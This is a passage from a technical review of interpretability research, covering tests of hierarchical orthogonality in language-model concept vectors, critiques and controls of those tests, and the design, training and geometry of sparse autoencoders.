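To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and links each set to the more general one above it. They combined each set's words with those of all the sets below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each token in 2,048 dimensions. In that vocabulary, 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets had at least 50 words.

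They estimated each vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis. The vector is (u · m)u, where m and C are the mean and covariance of g(y) over the words in the set, and u is C⁻¹m scaled to length one. This favours directions on which the words' projections are far from zero and close together, as the theory requires. Fifty words can't determine a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so they used a standard estimator that shrinks it towards a multiple of the identity.

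The most convincing result comes from words that weren't used to fit the vectors. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a set's words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the predicted value for members is 1. The held-out words came out near 1 and random words near 0. When they randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, the held-out words also fell to about 0. So the animal vector picks out animals it wasn't fitted to because of how the model places their words.

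They next added contrast vectors of length one to the activation and averaged the change in the log-odds between words over all pairs from the two sets. The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs.

| Vector added | Change in its own contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
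| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. As in the LLaMA-2 experiments, they don't depend on context. In whitened coordinates, the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so two unrelated words differ by about 1.4 along a random direction. The scatter in the last column is about that large, and a random vector would also have left mammal-to-reptile roughly unchanged on average. One problem with the large values is that the vectors were fitted and tested on the same words. With plain averages as the vectors, two sets of 100 random words each would score about 6.4.

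Park and colleagues tested orthogonality by computing the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent throughout the hierarchy. The cosines were close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the Gemma cosines were not close to 0.

### The objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are trivial in a high-dimensional space. They begin with two unit vectors that point in independent random directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. In Gemma-2B that is 0.022, which is hard to tell from zero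 on a plot.

They then argue that whitening makes the vocabulary behave like random vectors. This is true by construction in one respect. If all the whitened token vectors have the same length, the root-mean-square cosine between tokens is 1/√d whatever the model has learned. But this fixes only the average over all pairs, so related words can still have large cosines if such pairs are few.

The strongest argument from Golechha and colleagues is an example with six tokens, the letters a to f, in a model with six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors orthogonal. In the example, a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and the bleggs are divided into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). These categories are meaningless, yet the theorem holds for them. If each letter's vector has length 1, the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c. Its dot product with a and its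 squared length are both 1/3, so it is orthogonal to "lant minus blegg". The blegg vector and "blegg minus rube" are also both orthogonal to "lant minus nant". Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a plain sum, which would make its dot product with "lant minus blegg" −2, but the length that the theory prescribes gives the average. Subtracting the mean of the vocabulary first, as Park and colleagues do, changes the cosines between letters from 0 to −0.2 but preserves all three orthogonality relations.

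Any full-rank unembedding matrix, trained or not, would give the same result. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues reply that most of them will be nearly orthogonal, and that made-up hierarchies should therefore satisfy the theorem with errors of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. On their view, a finding of orthogonality is meaningful only if the error is clearly smaller than that.

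Golechha and colleagues supported this objection by running the original code on other inputs. One was a set of emotions, each represented by a list of words. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, gives samples from these lists, such as "mirth", "thrill" and "bliss" for joy. When the joy words were projected onto the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, they clustered around zero on the sadness axis. The researchers had expected negative values, since joy and sadness are opposites. Another input consisted of five nonsense categories of about 100 words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for these categories looked like those for animals, as did plots made with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

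The nonsense categories are a fair objection to that kind of plot. Park and colleagues plotted animal words using vectors fitted to those same words. In 2,048 dimensions, 100 random vectors project much more strongly onto their own average than the rest of the vocabulary does, so any list of words will look like a real category.

The result for joy is weaker evidence than it seems. The sadness vector represents the feature "is a kind of sadness", and according to the theory, every word without that feature has a projection of zero onto it, including both "bliss" and "gravel". Negative projections would be expected on the vector for the contrast between joy and sadness, which is a different vector. Golechha and colleagues also object that steering in both directions is impossible in a space where opposites look orthogonal, but one could use the contrast vector for that.

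They make the same point about polytopes, and it seems right. A few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, and their nonsense categories formed one.

### Park's reply and its controls

Kiho Park answered in public and conceded that the first version of the paper had too few baselines. The published version has three.

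In the first control, Park and colleagues replaced each true parent with a randomly chosen feature. The cosine moved far from zero, and they concluded that high dimension alone doesn't explain their result. This conclusion is correct but modest. When one of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is subtracted from the other, the difference makes an angle of 135 degrees with the vector subtracted, a cosine of −0.71. Unrelated vectors therefore fail the test, and near-orthogonality between parent and child would count against the theorem. Lee and colleagues say in their survey that the contrast with random parents mostly reflects the fact that a random vector has nonzero length. The control rules out the crude form of the objection, that any nearly orthogonal vectors would pass. It doesn't address the six-letter example, where the child's words are all among the parent's.

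For the second control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but left the word lists unchanged. A parent list might now contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and its child list would contain the first three. The cosines stayed near zero. The critics were therefore right that the test can't distinguish a real hierarchy from a random one when the child's list lies inside the parent's. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. In a list of N nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length, every vector has the same dot product with the list's average, because each contributes 1/N of that average. Any sub-list then projects onto the average as far as the whole list does, which is all the theorem requires.

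In the third and most important control, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each set, so a mammal word could be in the sample for "mammal" but not in the sample for "animal". The cosines stayed near zero with the real unembedding vectors, but with shuffled vectors they fell to around −0.2, about nine times the size of the typical chance value.

A short calculation reproduces that figure. Suppose the vectors are averages of random, nearly orthogonal word vectors. The animal vector then has a positive dot product with the words in its own sample and roughly none with the rest. Because 30% of the mammal sample is missing from the animal sample, the mammal sample doesn't project far enough onto the animal vector. The expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. In the real model, the missing words make little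 difference, because mammal words left out of the animal sample project onto the animal vector about as far as those included in it.

Set inclusion alone therefore can't explain the result. The result reflects a real fact about the vocabulary, but a smaller one than the theorem suggests, and close to what the held-out words had already shown. The parent's and child's samples also still overlap, with an average of 70% of the words in the child's sample appearing in the parent's. Samples with no words in common would make a cleaner test.

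The cosines between noun vectors may be better evidence of semantic structure than the right angles. Park and colleagues plotted these cosines for all pairs of nouns and found that they followed distances in WordNet. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" had clearly positive cosines. In the shuffled version, parents and children still resembled each other because their word lists overlap, but siblings became nearly orthogonal. Siblings have few words in common, so their similarity in the original version has to come from the model. Park and colleagues present this similarity as a prediction because both vectors contain the animal vector, but the theorem doesn't strictly imply it. In the three-word model, the mammal vector (1, 1) and the bird vector (1, −1) share the component (1, 0) but are orthogonal.

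Park pointed out that the critics' emotion plot didn't use a vector for joy, although its caption claimed that sadness was orthogonal to "sadness minus joy". When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so the caption was wrong. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten times the chance level, so whitening hadn't made these two concepts orthogonal. The positive sign is consistent with two kinds of emotion having something in common. The 0.68 is less informative, because the cosine would be 0.71 if sadness and joy were orthogonal and their vectors had equal length.

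Park said that the contribution on polytopes was to give the vectors lengths, from which the polytopes follow. The theory predicts that the words in each category cluster at that category's corner of the polytope, which need not be true of random categories. Park described the actual words as slightly dispersed.

### Tests on mathematical concepts and in other layers

Mathematics has unusually clear hierarchies. For example, every group is a monoid by definition. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used these hierarchies to test concept vectors in reasoning models from DeepSeek. A language model generated up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, and Gangloff recorded the activation at the last token of each text.

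Applied to 120 pairs of a structure and a more general one above it, the whitened estimator of Park and colleagues gave no sign of hierarchical orthogonality. The cosine between child-minus-parent and parent was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random, unrelated concepts. The prediction was 0. For two vectors of equal length with cosine ρ, this quantity equals

−√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is −0.71 when ρ = 0. The figures for true parents correspond to a ρ of 0.08 to 0.10, so a structure and its parent were almost as orthogonal as two unrelated concepts.

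The plain difference of means, without whitening, came closer to hierarchical orthogonality. Gangloff measured how far texts about a concept project onto its parent's vector, relative to texts about the parent itself. Hierarchical orthogonality requires a ratio of 1, and the averages were 0.72 to 0.85. But the ratio seems to measure how close two concepts are in subject rather than whether one includes the other. Among concepts at the same distance in the graph of definitions, more general structures scored no higher than unrelated ones, and simple word statistics of the texts gave the same pattern.

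The models' activations contained information about which objects belong to which structures, but the concept vectors did not capture it. A linear probe on statements such as "x is a group" ranked true statements above near misses, in which the object belongs only to a more general structure, about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion-parameter one. This held even for structures that were absent from the probe's training data.

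This doesn't directly refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns unembedding vectors and sets of single tokens, while Gangloff's vectors come from texts at inner layers and the concepts often have names several tokens long. The comparison is still instructive because the texts about groups are not a subset of the texts about monoids. The estimator was therefore not given nested lists, and the right angle didn't appear.

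Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, a study of 44 vision and language models. They represented each concept by the average of its members and took the hierarchy from WordNet. The cosine between parent and child averaged about 0.72, and the child-minus-parent difference was nearly orthogonal to the parent at every layer. For siblings, these differences had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other.

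Averaging could account for much of this. When a parent's members include those of its children, the same arithmetic applies as in the shuffled control. If a parent lies at the average of its k children, the children's differences from it sum to zero. If those differences are also similar in length, their average pairwise cosine is about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five.

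*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also extends the analysis to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens. According to Nava and Wyart, whose study appeared a month later, it shows that a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. This could be true even if none of the representations were orthogonal, since a linear map can rotate and stretch vectors freely.

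### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

If the orthogonality in the vocabulary isn't wholly trivial, the model must have got it from somewhere. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. For words i and j they define

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M_ij is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance would have it. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a simple method for learning word vectors, roughly finds vectors whose dot products reproduce this matrix.

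Nava and Wyart found that in Wikipedia text, M_ij falls off with the distance between two words in the WordNet tree, approximately as 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · distance). They then replaced the real matrix with this formula to study the resulting geometry. Because swapping the two branches below any node of a symmetric binary tree leaves all distances unchanged, the matrix's main axes of variation can be chosen so that each either takes one value per level of the tree or has opposite signs on two sibling branches. They prove that the axes for broader splits come first. In a tree of organisms, for example, the first split separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

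They compared this prediction with word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled baselines did. For Gemma, the match didn't depend on whitening.

Finally, they repeated the test of Park and colleagues, with separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors computed from the distance formula alone. The child-minus-parent vectors were again close to orthogonal to the parent vectors, but not when the parents were shuffled. The cosines weren't exactly zero even though the artificial vectors contain no noise.

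The right angles come from averaging over categories and don't hold for single words. The formula gives the vectors for two neighbouring words, such as "animal" and "bird", a cosine of 0.29, so the difference "bird" minus "animal" has a cosine of about −0.60 with "animal". Only the vectors for the whole sets of animals and birds are close to the right angles described by the theorem.

This result counts against both sides. The artificial vectors lose the pattern when their assignment to words is shuffled, so it depends on real regularities of language and isn't merely a product of whitening and high dimension. But co-occurrence counts also produce the pattern, with no steering vectors and no need to keep "animal" separate from "mammal or bird", so finding it in a language model is no evidence that the model manipulates the levels of a hierarchy independently. Nava and Wyart go further and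 conclude that function doesn't drive the organisation. Their experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce it, but not that co-occurrence is the cause in Gemma. Park and colleagues set out to describe what linear representations must look like if they exist, and left open why training would produce them.

The co-occurrence account also fits the middle layers of Gemma and Llama less well than the unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart found much less agreement with the predicted tree structure in those layers, though still more than in shuffled data.

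## How a sparse autoencoder finds feature directions

Word pairs and WordNet sets yield directions only for concepts that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead estimates both the feature vectors vᵢ and the coefficients xᵢ of the additive picture from a large sample of activations.

### Encoding and decoding one activation

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer on 40 million stretches of text for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They took the activations at 250 tokens from each stretch and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many texts. They trained on about 8 billion activations, each a list of 512 numbers from the hidden units of the feed-forward block. Later projects usually include the residual stream of much larger models and train a separate autoencoder for each layer.

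The encoder turns an activation h into a list f of latent values, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

Each row of E is the encoder vector of one latent, and each column of D is its decoder vector. The vector b is a learned centre for the activations, c holds one bias per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gradient descent adjusts E, D, b and c.

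Suppose a model has three dimensions and its autoencoder has four latents. A token in a French contract has the activation h = (3, 2, 1). With b = (0.8, 0.4, 1) and c = 0, the encoder's input is h − b = (2.2, 1.6, 0). The encoder keeps only the two largest scores.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, −0.75, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
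| legal text | (0, 1.25, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| question | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| number | (0, 0.25, 1) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |

The decoder adds up the active latents:

ĥ = (0.8, 0.4, 1) + 1 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The reconstruction is exact. If the weak response of the number latent had stayed in, the result would have been (3, 2.24, 1.32).

The encoder needs its own vectors because the decoder vectors for French and legal text overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. If the encoder used the decoder vectors, the French latent would score 2.2 instead of 1 and the legal latent 2.6 instead of 2, because each would pick up part of the other. The French latent's encoder vector, (1, −0.75, 0), has zero dot product with the legal decoder vector, so legal text doesn't add to the French score. Bricken and colleagues saw the same adjustment in a trained autoencoder.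 Three latents for different kinds of strings in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work in a comment published with it, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

### The loss and the threshold

The original training loss, averaged over the activations, is

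L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …).

Minimizing the squared length of the error makes the reconstruction more accurate, while minimizing the sum of the latent values, called the L1 penalty, makes the latents sparser. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. With λ = 0.32, the best values for the example are 0.9 and 1.9 instead of 1 and 2. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.032, but the penalty falls from 0.96 to 0.896. Finding the best values for a fixed dictionary is a problem statisticians call the LASSO. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes the encoder as an attempt to approximate the LASSO solution in a single pass. Apart from its speed, the approximation appealed to Bricken and colleagues because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language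 model itself cannot access, whereas the encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own feed-forward layers.

Newer designs separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength.

| Design | Latents that stay active | Sparsity term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all with a positive score | λ times the sum of the latent values |
| TopK | the k with the largest scores | none |
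| JumpReLU | all with a score above a learned threshold | λ times the number of active latents |

In the example, TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both set the number latent to zero and leave the other values at exactly 1 and 2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. But TopK uses k latents for every token, however simple the text, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. The count of active latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training JumpReLU's thresholds. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, therefore use an approximate gradient. They also penalize departures from a target number of active latents, rather than the count itself.

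Without a further constraint, training could reduce the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser, by dividing every latent value by ten and making every decoder vector ten times longer. The reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would fall by 90%. Researchers therefore usually rescale each decoder vector to length one after every training step. TopK doesn't need this constraint, though Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly reduced the error.

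Another practical problem is dead latents, which never fire. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative scores, so a latent whose score is negative on every text receives no gradient and cannot recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead began training with each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

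An autoencoder can reach a low loss without learning meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with one latent active, without finding any structure. At realistic sizes, the remaining reconstruction error also matters. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

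### Labels, ablation and steering

Training produces latents identified only by number. To label one, researchers collect texts on which it activates strongly and look for what they share. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, researchers use a language model to do this. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per latent, some with strong activations, some with weak ones and some chosen at random, and had it write a short description. A fresh copy of Claude then used the description to predict the latent's values on about 60 other examples. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

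High scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Bricken and colleagues ran the same procedure on a transformer with random weights, and its latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of the random model's latents fired on a single token, which is easy to describe. However, human raters, who also considered each latent's effect on the output, preferred the trained model's latents. A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" scored well under an earlier method.

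*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the usual contrastive method for finding the latents that correspond to a known concept. The method runs texts with and without the concept through the encoder and picks the latents whose average values differ most between the two sets.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a latent affects the model's behaviour. They subtract fᵢdᵢ, the latent's value times its decoder vector, from the activation h and run the rest of the model on the result. Removing the legal latent from the example gives (3, 2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 0.4, 1), and the French latent still has the value 1. Because the subtraction starts from h rather than the reconstruction ĥ, any reconstruction error is present in both the original and ablated runs and cannot distort the comparison.

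Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to h. Adding 3 · (1, 0, 0) raises the French latent from 1 to 4 and leaves the legal latent at 2. Adding three times the encoder vector would also raise the French latent, but it would push the legal score from 2 to −0.8 and switch that latent off. The same leak occurs when a probe is used as a steering vector. The encoder vector is therefore the right one for detection, and the decoder vector is the right one for intervention.

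*Qwen-Scope* describes a case in which a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-known case, in which Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge until its chatbot brought the bridge into every answer. These cases show that some latents have the effect their labels suggest, but they were chosen for illustration. Peng and colleagues also review two large evaluations in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts named in advance and at steering towards them. They argue that the advantage of sparse autoencoders is in discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified.

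### From sparse coding to open suites

Gao and colleagues trace the method to 1993, when Mallat and Zhang described signals as sparse combinations of vectors from an overcomplete dictionary, which has more vectors than the signal has dimensions. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary from the data, an approach that became influential in image processing. Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013. Sparse autoencoders trained directly on images in that period found latents for simple patterns such as edges.

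A few researchers applied the idea to language models in 2021 and 2022, but it became popular in 2023 through parallel studies by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for the first Gemma Scope.

Current designs are similar to these. Gemma Scope 2 applies JumpReLU autoencoders to every layer of five Gemma 3 models. They have up to about a million latents and are trained to target between 10 and 150 active latents per token. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK autoencoders with k = 50 or 100 on every layer of seven Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 latents per layer. Both Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's recent work also use transcoders, which have the same structure but predict a feed-forward block's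 output from its input.

Other unsupervised methods now compete with learned dictionaries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the list of latents with a written description, from which a second language model reconstructs the activation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly, without any such decomposition. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. However, these neurons are the hidden units of feed-forward blocks, and many dictionaries describe the residual stream instead.

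### Where an inner product enters

The 0.6 cosine between the French and legal decoder vectors depends on the coordinates. Suppose that an invertible matrix A replaces every activation h with Ah. Yao and colleagues show that an autoencoder can follow this change exactly, with

D → AD, E → EA⁻¹, b → Ab.

The encoder then computes

EA⁻¹(Ah − Ab) + c = E(h − b) + c,

so every latent keeps its value on every text. Decoder vectors change in the same way as steering vectors, and encoder vectors in the same way as read-outs.

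In the example, let A have the rows (1, −0.75, 0), (0, 1.25, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The French decoder vector stays at (1, 0, 0), while the legal one moves from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The angle between them grows from 53 to 90 degrees, but the four latents are still 1, 2, 0 and 0. The latent values therefore contain no information about whether the decoder vectors are orthogonal.

The training loss does depend on the coordinates. A reconstruction error r = h − ĥ becomes Ar, and its squared length becomes

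‖Ar‖² = rᵀAᵀAr.

This equals the old value for every r only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, that is, if A is a rotation or a reflection. With the L1 penalty, the error in the example was (0.16, 0.08, 0), with a squared length of 0.032. In the new coordinates it is (0.1, 0.1, 0), with a squared length of 0.02. The best latent values also change, from 0.9 and 1.9 to 0.84 and 1.84. An autoencoder trained on Ah is therefore generally not a transformed copy of one trained on h. Minimising the squared error in the new coordinates is the same as minimising rᵀMr in the old ones, with M = AᵀA. Standard training thus already uses the Euclidean inner product, and training on whitened activations would use a different one.

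The constraint on the length of the decoder vectors has a similar effect. After the change of coordinates, decoder vector i has length sᵢ. Restoring it to length one means dividing it by sᵢ and multiplying the latent's value by sᵢ to compensate. The L1 penalty then becomes λ(s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …), which penalizes some latents more than before. Under TopK, the same rescaling can change which k scores are largest. JumpReLU is less sensitive to the rescaling, because its penalty counts active latents regardless of their values, and its thresholds can be rescaled too.

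Euclidean geometry enters the objective itself only in these two places, but some preparatory steps also use it. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before encoding it. Starting each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector also requires an inner product, since the two transform differently under a change of basis.

The latents have coordinates of their own, and here sparsity does what an inner product cannot. For any invertible matrix B,

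Df = (DB)(B⁻¹f),

so without a sparsity penalty one could mix the latents arbitrarily and get the same reconstructions. Suppose one replaced the French and legal latents with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. A French token with no legal content would go from the values (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), with two active latents instead of one. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on the individual latents reduces this freedom to signed permutations, which renumber the latents and may reverse some of their signs. ReLU then removes the signs, because a latent that is positive on some text would become negative after a reversal, and ReLU cannot output negative values. Only the numbering remains free.

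This argument covers mixtures that leave the penalty unchanged for every possible list of values. Real texts contain only some combinations of values, and a mixture can lower the penalty on some of them. For example, it could change a token's values from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), which needs only one latent. Whether the data determine a single dictionary therefore depends on how often features occur together, which is a question about the uniqueness of sparse codes.

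Latents cannot be negative, so a latent can add its decoder vector but not subtract it. An autoencoder may therefore need two latents to represent a contrast such as male versus female, which a single direction could represent with positive and negative coefficients. The two latents' decoder vectors can point in opposite directions, at a cosine of −1, like the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition.

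Nothing in the standard objective rewards orthogonal decoder vectors. Angles do affect the loss, since expanding the squared error gives a term 2fᵢfⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) for every two latents that fire together, but the best angle is the one that fits the activations. Suppose the legal decoder vector in the example were fixed at (0, 1, 0), at a right angle to the French one. An English contract with a legal strength of 2 contributes 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the activation. To reconstruct this, the French latent would have to fire at 1.2 on an English text, and the latent values would add up to 2.8 instead of 2. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower at the original 53-degree angle. If a trained dictionary is nearly orthogonal, the cause must be the activations, or the fact that random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

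## What sparsity and orthogonality can each determine

A standard sparse autoencoder does not constrain the angles between its decoder vectors, and those angles depend on the choice of coordinates. After training, there may therefore be an inner product under which all the latents are orthogonal. Whether one exists depends only on the number of latents and whether they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

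### Orthogonal under some inner product

Take d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, make them the columns of a matrix G, and set M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. The inner products of all pairs are the entries of

GᵀMG = GᵀG⁻ᵀG⁻¹G = I,

so every vector has length one and is orthogonal to all the others. With fewer than d vectors, one can add arbitrary independent ones until there are d and then use the same formula. Any set of up to d independent vectors is therefore orthogonal under a suitable inner product, whatever the vectors stand for. For example, some M would make all 27 of the concept directions that Park, Choe and Veitch estimated in LLaMA-2 orthogonal, including those of the related verb forms. Their causal inner product is informative because they did not fit it to those directions.

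A d-dimensional space cannot contain more than d nonzero vectors that are all orthogonal to each other. Suppose that nonzero vectors v₁, v₂, … are mutually orthogonal under M and that c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with vⱼ leaves cⱼ⟨vⱼ, vⱼ⟩ = 0, because every other term is zero. Since vⱼ is nonzero, cⱼ = 0. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors.

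The choice of M can change which vectors in a plane are orthogonal, but it cannot make three nonzero vectors all orthogonal to one another. For example, let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). Under the ordinary dot product, a and b are orthogonal, and c has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes a and c orthogonal, but the cosine between a and b becomes −0.71. The M with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives every pair a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. No inner product brings all three cosines below 0.5 in absolute value.

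The same obstacle can arise with few vectors in a large space. If the French-to-Spanish direction were exactly the sum of the French-to-German and German-to-Spanish directions, the three would lie in a plane, and no M could make them all orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on a model with 2,304 dimensions has too many feature directions for all of them to be orthogonal under any inner product. The latents form 134 million pairs, while the symmetric 2,304 × 2,304 matrix M that defines the inner product has only about 2.7 million free entries. A small linearly independent set is always orthogonal under some inner product, so claiming that one exists is uninformative. An informative claim has to fix the inner product beforehand, and for an overcomplete dictionary it can only be about near-orthogonality.

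### How close to orthogonal a large dictionary can be

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two of its vectors. Welch published a lower limit on it in 1974. For n vectors in d dimensions, with n > d,

coherence ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the lower bound on the largest squared inner product. The n vectors are scaled to length one, and their inner products form an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero because the vectors have only d dimensions, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/d. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries, of which the diagonal contributes n. The squares of the other n(n − 1) entries therefore add up to at least n²/d − n. Their mean is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and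 the largest square is at least as large as the mean.

The argument does not depend on which inner product is used to compute the entries, so the bound holds under every M. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is exactly 0.5.

For d = 2,304 and n = 16,384, the bound is 0.019. A pair of random directions typically has a cosine of 1/√2304, or 0.021, so the average overlap of random vectors is already close to the minimum. Their coherence would be much higher, about 0.12, because it is the largest cosine among 134 million pairs. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) describes a construction from finite-field theory that keeps every cosine below a constant divided by √d. For random vectors, the largest cosine is greater by a factor of about √(log d).

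An average overlap near the minimum is thus no evidence that a model has arranged its features well. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured the interference that remains when each feature of a code is read with its best linear read-out. In random codes, the mean square of this interference was within 0.05% of the minimum. In their extreme example, a code made of several copies of one orthonormal basis has exactly the minimum average overlap, yet nothing can distinguish a feature from its copies.

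### How many features a linear read-out can separate

Interference limits how accurately one can read a feature's strength from an activation. If at most k of n features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, one can read feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's unit vector. Each other active feature adds an error of at most the coherence μ, so the total error is at most kμ. Random vectors have a coherence below ε/k once the dimension d is of order (k/ε)² log n. For a fixed error ε, it is therefore enough for d to be of order k² log n.

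Garg and colleagues prove that one cannot do much better. Any linear read-out that works for every combination of k features takes at least on the order of

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

dimensions. Large cosines between the feature vectors would not prove this, because the read-out vectors can differ from them. Garg and colleagues instead study the matrix of dot products wᵢ · vⱼ between read-out vectors and feature vectors, whose rank is at most d. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every moderately large group of features therefore contains an interfering pair. Counting such pairs shows that some read-out responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and when these k features are active together the error exceeds ε.

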